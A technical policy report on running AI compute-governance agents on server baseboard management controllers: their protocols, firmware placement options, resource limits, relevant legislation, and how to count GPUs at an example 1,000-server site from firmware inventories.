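# Running AI compute governance agents on server baseboard management controllers

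## Baseboard management controllers and what a governance agent would do

A baseboard management controller (BMC) is a small separate computer on a server's main circuit board that monitors and controls the server, even when the server is off. Nearly every data-center server has one. Data-center staff use it to read temperatures and fan speeds, update firmware (low-level software stored on the device itself) and restart a crashed machine without walking to the rack.

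Compute governance means regulating AI through the hardware it needs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the usual reasons for focusing on hardware. Outsiders can detect large training runs because they need physical sites that draw a lot of power. Governments can restrict who gets advanced chips. The number of arithmetic operations in a training run can be counted, and it roughly indicates what the resulting model can do. Many proposals in this field would add new circuits to the AI chips themselves. Another possibility is to run a governance agent on the small computer that already sits beside the chips. A governance agent is software that reports on or restricts AI chips on behalf of a party other than the server's owner.

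### A second computer inside the server

In *Lights Out*, the security researcher HD Moore describes the controller as an always-on server attached to your server. It has its own processor, memory, flash storage, operating system and user accounts, and shares none of these with the host (the server's main processors and their operating system). Reinstalling the host's operating system or replacing its disks leaves the controller's software untouched.

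The controller is "always on" because a standby circuit powers it whenever the server is plugged in. It boots and starts listening on the network while the host is still off. The host starts only when someone presses the power button or sends a command through the controller. When the host shuts down, the controller keeps running until the server loses mains power.

On some servers, the controller has its own network port and cable. On others, it shares the host's network card through a side channel that sorts traffic by address. The board's designer usually chooses between the two, but the same chip supports both, and an administrator can often switch between them with one command. Engineers call access through the controller out-of-band and access through the host's operating system in-band.

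A single login to the controller gives a remote user control of the server's keyboard, screen, mouse, boot media, firmware updates and power. Little of this access concerns what the server is computing, and the controller does not run the host's programs. Some models have limited access to host memory (a 16-megabyte window on one older HPE controller, according to Moore). In ordinary use, the controller's information about a graphics processing unit (GPU), the chip that does most AI work, comes from the GPU's own firmware.

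Controllers run several families of firmware, so there is no single program to which an agent could be added. HPE uses iLO, Dell uses iDRAC, Lenovo uses XCC, and Supermicro ships its own. The firmware company AMI supplies MegaRAC to server makers, who often sell it under their own names. Large cloud companies and a growing number of server makers use OpenBMC, which is open-source and based on Linux. The families differ a good deal in design. One generation of iLO is a single program image on a specialised real-time operating system with no file system, while OpenBMC looks much like any small Linux machine. Moore collected 282 firmware versions from 40 vendors, a rough indication of how many variants an agent meant for every server would have to fit. Researchers have also found serious flaws in most of these families.

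### How the controller exchanges information

Five standards matter here. Two connect the controller to the outside world, and three work inside the server.

The Intelligent Platform Management Interface (IPMI), which dates from 1998, is the older way to manage a server through its controller. It uses compact binary commands for tasks such as reading a sensor, turning on the power, or clearing the event log. Redfish, which the industry body DMTF first published in 2015, does the same work through web requests. A management program sends the controller a request and gets back structured text, such as a list of the server's processors with their models and serial numbers. Many controllers support both.

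The controller builds that list, its firmware inventory, by querying the components inside the server and recording the firmware version each one reports. MCTP (Management Component Transport Protocol) carries messages between the controller and components such as GPUs, network cards and power supplies, over whatever internal wiring connects them. PLDM (Platform Level Data Model) defines the contents of many of these messages, including components' descriptions of themselves, their sensor readings and new firmware files sent to them.

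The controller's list relies on components to describe themselves accurately. Moore points out that the MCTP path checks only that a component is present on the bus, so one that describes itself falsely is still listed. The Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) is designed to close this gap. A component that supports it holds a secret cryptographic key and a certificate from its manufacturer. The controller sends the component a random number, the component signs it with the key, and the signature shows that the component is the one named in the certificate. The same exchange can carry a signed fingerprint of the component's firmware.

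That fingerprint is an example of attestation, a signed statement by hardware about which software it is running. In a typical scheme, a chip computes a hash of the software before letting it run. The hash is a short number that changes if even one bit of the software changes. When a request arrives, the chip signs the hash together with a fresh random number, so that nobody can replay an old answer. The recipient checks the signature and compares the hash with a list of approved versions. A good attestation proves that the approved software is running, but not that the readings fed into it are true, which matters just as much for a governance agent.

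Each such check relies on an earlier one. A boot program checks the firmware, and something that runs before the boot program checks it in turn. The chain starts at the root of trust, which is the hardware or fixed code that must be correct for the later checks to be reliable. Usually this is a small program that the manufacturer has written permanently into a chip, along with a key for recognising the manufacturer's signature. If that program has a flaw, or if someone steals the signing key, all the later checks can pass even when the firmware is not trustworthy.

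### Three jobs, two parties and one example site

A governance agent on the controller could report which AI chips are in the server. It could also report how they are used, based on readings such as power draw and how busy each chip is. Finally, it could permit or stop their use, most simply by refusing to turn the server on without an operating license, a signed permission that expires unless renewed.

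A mistake does more harm in some of these jobs than in others. A wrong chip count leads to a question and perhaps a visit from an inspector, but wrongly refusing power stops all lawful work on the server, because the controller can only switch power for the whole machine, not for a single GPU or program.

The operator is the organization that owns or runs the servers and has administrator rights and physical access to them. The verifier is an outside party, such as a regulator or treaty body, that relies on the agent's reports. Ordinary management software is there for the operator's use and has no verifier, so the operator is free to turn it off or give it false data.

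How much the agent can do therefore depends heavily on what the operator wants. A cooperative operator wants the agent to work, perhaps because it makes an export license easier to get, and will help fix it when it breaks. A careless operator doesn't oppose the agent but lets firmware go out of date, leaves default passwords in place and ignores servers that stop reporting. A hostile operator tries to defeat it, including by physically tampering with the server. Ansari instead sorts adversaries by resources, into commercial actors, non-state groups and nation-states, and argues that governance hardware should aim to leave evidence of tampering because making tampering impossible is unrealistic. For a controller agent, it is more useful to sort operators by intention first, because a poor smuggler with physical access to one server is a greater threat than a rich but cooperative cloud company.

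The worked numbers assume an imagined data center, the example site, with 1,000 servers, each with one controller and eight GPUs, for a total of 8,000 GPUs. The site is big enough for serious AI training but small enough that satellites may not reliably detect it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the threshold for reliable satellite detection at about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 chips comparable to Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI GPU.

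### Which policies would want each job

Enforcing export controls mostly requires the first job. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and officials want to know whether a chip sold to a buyer in Malaysia, for example, is still there. An agent at the example site could report 8,000 serial numbers each day. A missing number would be a reason to investigate, but it would not by itself show where the chip had gone.

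A newer rule bears on the second job. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department closed a route by which Chinese companies rented advanced chips in data centers abroad. According to Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*, an overseas data center now needs a US license if it supplies more than 12 million points of processing performance to firms with headquarters in China. If these are the points that US export rules already use, an H100 counts for roughly 15,800 of them, so the limit is about 760 chips, or 95 of the example site's 1,000 servers. Checking compliance means knowing who is using which machines. A controller could at best show which servers are busy, because customer names are in the operator's billing system.

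Enforcing training-compute thresholds also requires usage reports. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations. Suppose the example site's GPUs are H100s, each able to perform about 10^15 operations a second, and a training run achieves 40% of that. The site then performs 8,000 × 0.4 × 10^15, or 3.2 × 10^18, operations a second and crosses the threshold in about 36 days. A verifier with accurate daily readings would know weeks ahead that the run was on course to cross it. Nobody has such readings at present. Ansari finds that the EU, US and UK approaches have all relied on compute figures reported by developers, with no independent technical way to check them.

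Proposed international agreements call for all three jobs. Koopmanschap and Barten compared the measures in eight proposals for treaties or similar agreements on advanced AI. Seven include a registry of chip locations and five include reporting of compute usage. For stopping use, three include offline licensing through firmware, four include kill switches, and six include at least one of the two. Enforcement measures are thus much more common in treaty proposals than in anything close to becoming law.

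*How to Catch a GPU*, by Koopmanschap and Barten, divides enforcement into three tasks: keeping monitored sites within the rules, tracking new chips into monitored sites, and finding undeclared chips. An agent would help with the first and somewhat with the second, but not with the third, because a hidden data center would not run one. An agent could miss many chips this way. Researchers at Epoch AI, which studies AI trends, could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them.

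### Chip-security legislation in the United States

The Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025, is the bill closest to creating a legal demand for such an agent. As of December 4, 2026, it had not become law, but it was closer to becoming law than it had ever been.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act on March 26, 2026. The bill requires the Commerce Department to establish security mechanisms for advanced chips that the United States exports, according to the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). The vote came a week after a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro was indicted for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news item posted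 by the Office of Senator Jim Banks, reported that senators would attach the bill and two other chip-export measures to the annual defense bill. The House passed its defense bill on July 22 by 219 votes to 206, while the Senate's was stuck, MeriTalk reported.

On December 3, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the negotiators needed, and that leaders of both chambers had already agreed to include the three bills. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), published the same day as Scott's endorsement, one advocate of AI regulation put the chance that at least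 a couple of the measures pass at up to 65%. That estimate may well be too low now.

The Chip Security Act could allow a controller agent. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a substitute text from July 2025, counts software, firmware, hardware and physical measures as chip security mechanisms. Its examples include periodic inventories at the buyer's site, certification by a US company that all its chips are accounted for, and signals exchanged with a trusted server to establish location. A controller could contribute to the inventory. With its own network connection, it could also answer location signals, but this would establish only the controller's location, not whether the GPUs were still attached to it.

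The same draft avoids the third job. It does not direct the Commerce Department to require mechanisms that hinder a chip's function, and it names kill switches as an example of such mechanisms. Its markup also appears to delete an earlier instruction to study workload verification and ways of modifying illicitly acquired chips. Legislators have since reworked the bill, and the 2026 House version, Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, opens with a government assessment of which mechanisms would allow reliable verification. The July 2025 wording is therefore a better guide to what legislators were willing to ask for, which was location and inventory, than to the final law.

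The industry's position on chip tracking has shifted unevenly. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia staff told him in technical discussions that the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for confirmation. It went further in practice on November 30. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin 2026) reports that Nvidia will require neoclouds outside the United States, which rent out GPU capacity, to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Faisal adds that the software can track processors for US government audits.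 Fleet Intelligence therefore already competes with a controller agent for the first job.

Nvidia has firmly opposed kill switches, and its objection applies to the agent's third job, withholding power. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025) quotes the company as saying in August 2025 that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", because such features would give hackers a way in. The agent needs no new switch in the chip, since the controller can already turn the server off. But anyone who steals the license-signing key, or takes over the service that issues licenses, could keep 1,000 servers switched off at once.

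### The case for retrofitting

The main argument for using the controller is that a governance agent could be deployed there sooner than on-chip mechanisms. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop full on-chip governance mechanisms, and that it would take another four years before enough of the new chips were in use. If work began in earnest at the end of 2026, the mechanisms would be widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034, and the millions of AI chips now in service would never have them. Controllers are already in the racks, have power and a network connection, and accept new firmware. If a server maker produced a suitable update, an operator could in principle install it across the example site without opening any servers.

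Ansari also argues that there is limited time to act. Chip controls are practical because a handful of companies make the chips, and that concentration may not last much longer than it would take to develop the new mechanisms. A weaker measure therefore has some value if it is available early.

A governance agent on the baseboard management controller is clearly weaker than an on-chip meter, at least against a hostile operator. An on-chip meter would count operations where they happen, whereas the controller relies on readings from the GPU's firmware and was designed to be controlled by the server's owner. Ansari considers a similar shortcut, reusing the performance counters already in H100s, and rates it the cheapest form of on-chip metering and the weakest against adversaries, because the counters are accessible through firmware and were designed for debugging. Much the same criticism applies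 to an agent that reads its figures over the server's management bus. The retrofit will also become less useful as operators replace today's GPUs, since new chips with better features could take over the work, so it makes most sense as a temporary measure.

The published surveys do not settle how good a bridge it would be. Ansari's taxonomy lists 20 hardware-level mechanisms. Its monitoring methods include cloud billing records, workload-classification software, customer identity checks, facility power meters and three designs for on-chip metering. None of these puts the governance software on a server's management controller. In Koopmanschap and Barten's tables, the nearest category is off-chip verification, which four of the eight proposals include and which they describe in terms of power and network measurements. They consider it an open question whether such measures could cover every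 chip that lacks built-in security. The management controller is not among their categories, and neither survey works out which software would run on it, who would sign that software, or what the operator could do to it.

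## Choosing where the agent's software runs

A governance agent could run in four places. A server maker could build it into the signed firmware it already ships for its controllers. An engineer could add it to an OpenBMC image as a background service. The agent could also run on a separate machine, logging in to many controllers over Redfish to collect their readings. Or it could run in the host's operating system and mostly bypass the controller, as Nvidia's fleet-monitoring software does.

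An agent that runs deeper in the system is harder for an operator to remove, but more companies have to cooperate before anyone can install it. A polling program could probably be running at the example site within weeks, while a feature in a server maker's firmware has to wait until that company is willing to write and sign it.

### Two ways into the controller's firmware

A server maker that adopted the agent would include it in the next controller update and sign the complete file. The controller checks the signature before installing the update, so an operator can't remove the agent and install the rest. Supermicro lists signed firmware and anti-rollback, which blocks a return to older versions, among its servers' security features. Barring flaws in the signing or update checks, these features would make it hard to go back to a release without the agent. But neither feature forces operators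 to install the update, so a careless operator who has not updated the controllers since delivery would not have the agent.

An agent in the maker's firmware also has the most access and control. It can use sensors that the maker does not expose over Redfish, and it can refuse a power-on request before the host starts. But most such firmware is closed, so a verifier would largely have to trust the maker's account of what the agent does.

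OpenBMC is open source, so anyone can read its code, write a service for it and build a complete image. Large cloud companies already build their own images and could add an agent without asking a firmware supplier. On other servers, the open code helps less because the controller may accept only images that the server maker has signed.

Some newer servers offer a way around this because their controller sits on a plug-in card that follows an industry standard, the Datacenter Secure Control Module. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, discuss replacing that card with one made for governance, and note that Nvidia's NVL72, a rack-sized system of 72 GPUs, is mostly compatible with the standard. A verifier could then supply cards that hold its own keys. But someone would have to open every server, which would lose the main advantage of a retrofit.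 Petrie and Aarne also warn that the card's readings might be easier to fake because the card is not on the main data path.

### A program that polls from outside

Nvidia already publishes open-source software of this kind, called NICo, for data centers that rent out whole physical servers. A customer who rents a whole server controls everything on the host, so the *NICo* documentation lists among its principles that the machine is untrustworthy and that all monitoring must use out-of-band methods.

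NICo regularly queries every controller at a site. According to Nvidia's *Health Checks and Health Aggregation*, one service collects temperatures, fan speeds, power-supply readings and event logs, and another records components and firmware versions. NICo also compares the hardware it finds with the expected configuration, including the type and number of GPUs, though this check also uses data from the host. Since version 2.1, released in August 2026, a missing GPU triggers an alert. Nvidia has therefore already built much of an inventory agent, for operators to use. Omnia's *Configure iDRAC Telemetry* describes a similar collector for Dell servers, which polls each controller over Redfish and forwards the readings to a database.

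The requirements for managing the controllers over a network are modest. Nvidia's *BMC and Out-of-Band Setup* requires a separate management network that reaches every controller, and each controller's hardware address, username, password and chassis serial number. The controllers must support Redfish commands, including those for power control, firmware inventory and firmware updates. An agent that only reports could use a read-only account. One that withholds power would need an account with the right to switch servers on and off, but an operator with another such account could switch them back on.

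NICo is also an example of how much a polling program can depend on the operator. It discovers only the servers on a list that the operator supplies. If the operator of the example site left 50 servers off the list, the program would report 7,600 GPUs and no discrepancy. The operator can also replace NICo's health reports, and an empty replacement makes a faulty server count as fully healthy, although other users can see that an override is in place. These features are sensible in a management tool, but in a governance tool they would be weaknesses that the operator could exploit.

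### Nvidia's agent on the host

Fleet Intelligence, the software that Nvidia will require neoclouds outside the United States to use, began as an opt-in service. When Nvidia announced it in December 2025, it said that customers would install the software themselves and that it could not change GPU settings. The software became generally available in May 2026. Nvidia offers it free to GPU owners, operators and cloud tenants, and has published the agent's source code so that customers can check what it collects.

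The agent runs on each GPU server and sends its readings to Nvidia's cloud service. It gets detailed data with little effort by relying on Nvidia's GPU driver and monitoring libraries, which also run on the host. The data listed in Nvidia's *Data Collection Rationale* includes each GPU's serial number, unique identifier, firmware version, clock speeds and memory use, along with the server's public and private network addresses. By default, the agent sends data every minute, updates its inventory every hour and runs attestation once a day, according to Nvidia's *Configuration* page.

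The GPUs sign the attestations and a separate Nvidia service checks them, but only the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations support this. If the example site's GPUs are H100s, from the earlier Hopper generation, the agent would report 8,000 serial numbers without signatures from the chips.

The product has been moving closer to a governance tool. Since version 1.5, users have been able to request an inventory report with Nvidia's digital signature, according to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence* release notes. The signature proves that Nvidia issued the report, but the data still comes from the operator's machines. The notes for the two latest versions, 1.8 and 1.9, also mention an out-of-band collector alongside the host agent, so Nvidia has started reading GPU health through controllers too. The notes mention the collector only in bug fixes, and it is unclear how many sites use it.

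An operator, or a tenant who controls the host, can stop the host agent, lengthen its reporting interval to a day, or turn off inventory and attestation in a settings file. Nvidia's leverage over both is that it can refuse to sell more GPUs to a company whose servers stop reporting. That may well be enough for cooperative and careless operators, but it doesn't deter a smuggler who never expected to buy from Nvidia directly.

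### What the controller can run

Most controllers use a chip from the Taiwanese company ASPEED, and the two generations that matter for a retrofit are the AST2500 and the newer AST2600. *Aspeed family boards*, part of the documentation for the hardware emulator QEMU, lists one 800 MHz ARM core for the AST2500 and two 1.2 GHz cores for the AST2600. ServeTheHome's *Aspeed AST2600 Launched as Your Next-Gen BMC* adds that the AST2600 has a small third core for embedded tasks. Both chips are weak even compared with the processor in a cheap phone. Supermicro uses the AST2600 in three successive generations of its Intel and AMD servers.

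The amount of memory and flash storage depends on the board. The AST2500 supports up to 1 GB of memory, according to the chip seller AiChipLink (2025). One board maker's *BMC Firmware Function Specification* lists 32 MB of flash for the AST2500, which has to hold the firmware, sensor records and event log. Advantech's *SOM-RM10* (2025), a datasheet for an AST2600 module, lists up to 2 GB of memory and 128 MB of flash. The next chip, the AST2700, has four newer cores and faster memory, according to ServeTheHome, but it will mostly arrive in new servers.

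Flash storage is the tightest limit. OpenBMC's standard layout for a 32 MB chip leaves about 4 MB writable, and the operating system fills most of the rest. A compiled agent of a few hundred kilobytes should fit, but a Python agent with the usual machine-learning libraries would not.

### How an OpenBMC service gets readings and requests power actions

OpenBMC consists of many small programs that exchange information over D-Bus, a message system common on Linux machines. A GPU's power reading passes through them as follows:

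1. A configuration program identifies the boards in the server and publishes a list of the sensors that each one should have.
2. A sensor daemon, a background program for one type of sensor, finds its entries in the list and starts polling. For a GPU, it typically sends an MCTP message, and the GPU's firmware returns a number.
3. The daemon publishes the number on D-Bus as an object with a name, a value and a unit. Whenever the value changes, the daemon broadcasts the change.
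4. When a Redfish request arrives, a web server, bmcweb, finds the program that owns the object, fetches the value over D-Bus and returns it as structured text.

An agent would be one more program on this bus. It would subscribe to the broadcasts and receive the same numbers as bmcweb, without a password or web request. It could also follow events. Nvidia's *BlueField Troubleshooting Guide* shows a log entry for a 12-volt supply that has fallen to about 6 volts, below its warning threshold of 10.4 volts. Administrators can read the entry, which has an OpenBMC message identifier, over Redfish.

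Some GPU servers have a second controller on the board that carries the GPUs. The patent application *Power Throttling of High Performance Computing (HPC) Platform Components* (2023) describes a design in which the server's main controller gets power readings from this second controller and sends it commands to slow individual GPUs by different amounts. An agent on the main controller would then get its GPU readings through the second controller, so the verifier would have to trust that controller's firmware as well.

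The agent would shut the host down by writing "off" to the D-Bus property that holds the host's requested state. OpenBMC's state manager would then run the shutdown sequence and cut the host's power. When a user sends a normal Redfish shutdown request, bmcweb writes to the same property.

A request to power off the server doesn't keep it off, because any administrator can request power-on a second later. To keep it off, developers would have to change the power-on sequence so that it waits for the agent's approval. They would also have to deal with the physical power button, which can bypass the controller on some boards.

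### The data budget

The agent produces little data. If it records nine signals for each GPU once a second, such as power draw, temperature, clock speed and memory use, and each reading takes four bytes, a server with eight GPUs produces 8 × 9 × 4 = 288 bytes a second, or about 25 MB a day. All 1,000 servers at the example site would produce about 25 GB a day and 9 TB a year, which fits on one or two ordinary disks. The combined stream is about 2.3 megabits a second, and a single controller's gigabit network port could carry hundreds of times that much.

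Redfish's text format takes far more space than packed numbers. The voltage entry in Nvidia's guide uses more than 500 characters to record one event. At 500 bytes a reading, each server would send about 3.1 GB a day and the site about 3.1 TB. Grouping many readings into one report would reduce this substantially, but an agent on the controller avoids the problem by packing the numbers before it sends them.

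On a 32 MB board, the agent can't keep much history in flash. The writable 4 MB would fill up in about four hours, and constant rewriting would wear the chip out. Memory is a better place for it, since an hour of readings takes only about 1 MB. The agent would need 25 MB to avoid losing anything if the network failed for a day, which would fit on most boards. The processor may be a bigger constraint than storage. Publishing 72 fresh readings a second on D-Bus is a significant load for a single 800 MHz core that also runs a web server, and developers would have to measure it on each model.

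A small classifier would fit on the BMC. For example, once a minute the agent could calculate the average and spread of each signal on each GPU and feed the resulting 144 numbers to a neural network with one hidden layer of 64 units. The network would have about 9,400 parameters and take up 38 kilobytes. Each run would need roughly 9,400 multiplications, which even the AST2500 should finish in about a millisecond or less. It is harder to say whether such a classifier could recognize training accurately.

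The advantage of running the classifier on the controller is that only the verdict would have to leave the site. However, a hostile operator would then have a copy of the classifier and could study what triggers it. A verifier that can get permission to receive the raw readings would do better to classify them centrally.

However, the controller could not check the GPUs' calculations. Petrie and Aarne would like a governance processor to be able to repeat the work of one of a Blackwell chip's many compute units, which they estimate is about 1/192 of the chip's capacity. If the whole chip performs around 2 × 10^15 operations a second, the processor would need to perform about 10^13. The AST2600's two main cores can perform perhaps 10^10 at best, about a thousandth of that.

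### Who has to agree, and who signs

| Placement | Who must agree | Who signs the code | What an unwilling operator can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server maker's firmware | The server maker, often its firmware supplier, and the operator | The server maker | Decline the update |
| OpenBMC service | Whoever builds the image, and the operator | The server maker, or the operator on custom-built servers | Decline the update, or sign an image without the agent if it holds the key |
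| Polling program | The operator | Nobody needs to sign firmware | Withhold passwords or leave servers off the list |
| Host agent | The operator, and any tenant who controls the host | Nobody needs to sign firmware | Stop the agent or change its settings |

Who holds the signing key matters more than who wrote the code. A cloud company that builds its own OpenBMC images usually holds the key for them, so it could easily add or remove an agent. Petrie and Aarne propose that governance hardware should accept an update only if enough members of a fixed group of parties have approved it. A controller could work this way if its boot code required one signature from the operator and another from the verifier. Controllers in use today generally require only one valid signature, so someone would first have to change the signature-checking code, with the consent of whoever holds the current key.

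A firmware supplier such as AMI could write the agent once and offer it to every server maker that uses MegaRAC. Each maker would still have to adapt it to its own boards, test it, sign it and support customers whose servers failed to start.

Supporting different BMCs adds development work. If an agent has to cover the six firmware families (iLO, iDRAC, XCC, Supermicro's own, MegaRAC and OpenBMC) on two hardware generations each, it needs 12 versions, and four updates a year would mean 48 releases to build, test and sign. Even the two ASPEED chips need separate compilation if the agent is to make full use of the newer one. A polling program avoids most of this work, but NICo 2.1 still needed new code to detect and manage Lenovo's version of one Nvidia rack system, despite using Redfish throughout.

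The polling program is the sensible place to start for counting chips at cooperative sites, since only the operator has to agree. An OpenBMC service is worth the extra work when a policy calls for withholding power and someone other than the operator holds the signing key. Server makers have little reason to build the agent into their own firmware unless a law requires it or a large customer asks for it.

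### Testing on emulated controllers

Developers can test much of an agent without a server. QEMU emulates several boards with ASPEED chips, and its documentation explains how to boot OpenBMC images on them. On an emulated board, a developer can check that the agent starts, fits in flash, receives D-Bus messages, recovers after a restart and leaves bmcweb working. The documentation lists the chip's MCTP controller and fan controller among the missing devices, so testing GPU readings that pass through the MCTP controller requires either real hardware or a stand-in that supplies made-up readings.

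Closed firmware is harder to emulate. In Moore's tests, OpenBMC booted completely, and so did some versions of MegaRAC. The firmware ATEN makes for Supermicro ran only in part, with individual programs started outside their normal system. HPE's real-time operating system did not boot. Developers could therefore test an OpenBMC agent cheaply, but they would have to buy HPE servers to test an agent for them.

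Emulation can also cover a whole rack. Janjua, O'Connell and Penica (2026) present *Cnuas*, an open-source platform that runs real OpenBMC images together with the firmware of six power supplies and six battery units, and provides their readings over Redfish. It needs only a PC with 16 GB of memory, though they recommend 64 GB. They have not established that the emulated power equipment behaves like physical equipment, and their emulated AI accelerator is an early prototype. An agent's developers could use Cnuas to test communication and error handling, but not to learn what readings AI training produces.

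For a polling program, the main concern is scale. NICo 2.1 includes a simulator that imitates controllers' Redfish responses without running their firmware. Nvidia used it to simulate 4,500 servers and 13,500 controller endpoints in one unattended run, so the example site's 1,000 servers would be well within the tested range. But NICo completed its entire setup process with these simulated servers, so a verifier who accepts Redfish responses alone cannot be sure that they come from physical machines. Confirming that would require signatures from the components themselves.

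Before a trial on production servers, developers can use an evaluation board. AMI's *MegaRAC Development Kit for the AST2600 BMC* combines such a board with a fan, a sensor board, a host system and a community edition of AMI's firmware. Developers can use the kit to test real sensor readings and power switching on a machine that nobody depends on. An operator could then install the agent on ten of the example site's servers and have it log each shutdown it would have ordered, without carrying them out.

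## Counting AI chips from firmware inventories

Counting GPUs is the easiest of the agent's jobs because the controller already keeps a list of the parts in its server. Server makers designed the list for technicians, who use it to order spares and update firmware. A verifier would use it to check that 8,000 particular GPUs are still at the example site. That should work fairly well with a cooperative operator but much less well with a hostile one, because the controller mostly copies what each component reports about itself.

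### How a GPU gets onto the list

On a server that follows DMTF's standards, the controller builds the list roughly as follows:

1. The controller finds the components on its internal buses and gives each one an endpoint ID, a short number that serves as its address for MCTP messages. Many components also have a fixed physical address in the wiring. DMTF's MCTP specification expects the controller to know those addresses in advance, from a stored setting or from its own firmware.
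2. The controller checks which kinds of message each component supports. OpenBMC publishes the results, so an agent can see which components support PLDM and which support SPDM.
3. The controller sends a PLDM request for device identifiers. Under DMTF's *PLDM for Firmware Update Specification*, a GPU that connects over PCI, the usual standard for plug-in cards, has to return four numbers. They give the vendor and type of the device, and the vendor and type of the board or subsystem it belongs to.
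4. Another PLDM request fetches the part data. DMTF's *Platform Level Data Model (PLDM) for FRU Data Specification* (2025) makes five fields mandatory: model, part number, serial number, manufacturer and manufacture date. (FRU stands for field replaceable unit, a part that a technician can swap on site.)
5. A third request fetches firmware versions. The reply covers each piece of firmware on the device, with the version now running and any newer version that is waiting for a restart.
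6. The controller publishes the results over Redfish. Each GPU gets a processor record, and a separate firmware inventory lists the versions.

GPUs don't always follow this path. A configuration template in Google's controller code, for a GPU in Nvidia's GB200 systems, uses Nvidia's own management messages instead of the PLDM ones. The controller fills in a unique ID for each GPU, but the manufacturer's name is written into the template. A record that names Nvidia as the manufacturer may therefore repeat text typed by a firmware developer, not information read from the chip.

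The controller can also be slow to detect that a GPU has been removed. MCTP has no way to detect a removal immediately, so the controller has to contact each component again and see which ones fail to reply. Once OpenBMC detects a removal, it deletes the component's entry. An agent therefore needs to store its own copy of each day's list, or the controller will have no record of the missing GPU.

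### Which fields identify a particular chip

The record below is for an imaginary H100, with invented values.

| Field | Value | What it identifies |
|---|---|---|
| Id | GPU_3 | A position in the server |
| Manufacturer | NVIDIA | The company |
| Model | H100 80GB | The product |
| PartNumber | 900-00000-0000-000 | A variant of the product |
| SerialNumber | 1650000000123 | One GPU module |
| UUID | 7d3e1c52-0a4b-4f6e-9b1d-2c8f5e60a713 | One GPU |
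| FirmwareVersion | 96.00.00.00.01 | A firmware build that many GPUs share |

Only the serial number and the UUID (universally unique identifier) distinguish one H100 from another. The four PCI numbers are the same for every H100 of a given variant. Endpoint IDs don't reliably identify a chip either, because the controller can reassign a removed component's ID to its replacement, and the same ID can occur on two separate MCTP networks.

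The serial number is the better choice for a register, because Nvidia prints it on a label that an inspector can read. The UUID is useful for catching mistakes. DMTF requires one for any component that technicians can swap while the server is running, so that the controller can tell when somebody has changed the device. A component that connects to several buses must return the same UUID on all of them, which lets an agent avoid counting it twice. MCTP, Redfish and the host's driver can each show a UUID for the same GPU, but the three may not match.

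The firmware inventory is a poor basis for counting chips. An example in NVIDIA's *Redfish APIs Support* shows 66 entries for a DGX B200 server, which has eight GPUs. The entries printed there have a name and a version number, and some are for small logic chips on the circuit boards. A firmware version can show whether a GPU needs an update, but it doesn't identify an individual GPU, because thousands may run the same version.

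Servers also vary in what they report. NVIDIA's (2023) guide to finding GPU serial numbers explains where the controllers of Dell, HPE and Lenovo servers display them. It warns that some controllers can't list them, and that reading them through Redfish is a fairly new feature that not every server supports. The GPU record in Lenovo's *GET* reference page has a serial number, part number, manufacturer and firmware version. The sample record for Intel's Gaudi 3 accelerator in Habana's *Redfish Data Model for Gaudi 3* has a serial number for the board but lists the model as "NA".

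Nvidia's own sample lists the GPU's model as "Generic Ampere" and gives the GPU the same serial number as the baseboard that carries it. These are probably placeholder values. But if eight real GPUs all returned the same placeholder serial number, an agent that counted distinct serial numbers would find only one GPU. Developers should therefore read the records from at least one real server of each model and compare them with the labels. They can also compare them with the output of nvidia-smi, Nvidia's command-line tool for the host, which prints the same serial numbers.

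### One day's count at the example site

To spot a missing GPU, the verifier needs a list of the GPUs that should be there, and that list shouldn't come only from the operator. The GPU maker's shipping records would be a good start. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a stricter system for treaties, which would track every new AI chip from the factory through testing and packaging to its installation in a monitored site. Either way, suppose the verifier has a register of 8,000 serial numbers, each with a server and a position.

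Suppose also that on the day of the count, the controllers in 998 servers report and those in the other two do not. Six of the reporting controllers belong to servers that are switched off. The GPUs in those six servers may be missing from the count, because some controllers list GPUs only while the host is running. Dell's *PowerEdge* support article confirms that its iDRAC controller leaves out the H100 baseboard by design when the server is off.

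The other 992 servers have room for 7,936 GPUs and send 7,935 records. The close match is partly luck. Four of the records are repeats, where a controller listed the same GPU twice under the same UUID. Removing them leaves 7,931. Three of the remaining records have serial numbers that aren't in the register, and one registered serial number appears in two servers. The agent has therefore found 7,927 of the expected 8,000 GPUs, and 73 are unaccounted for.

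| What the agent found | Expected GPUs not seen | Likely innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Server switched off, controller reporting | 48 | Maintenance, or no work to do |
| Controller silent | 16 | Loose cable, changed password or crashed controller |
| No GPU at a position in a running server | 5 | Dead GPU, or one away for repair |
| Unregistered serial number at a position | 3 | Warranty replacement |
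| Serial number that another server also reports | 1 | Factory or software error |
| Total | 73 | |

An agent that compared only totals would have reported a shortfall of 65 and missed the three swapped GPUs entirely.

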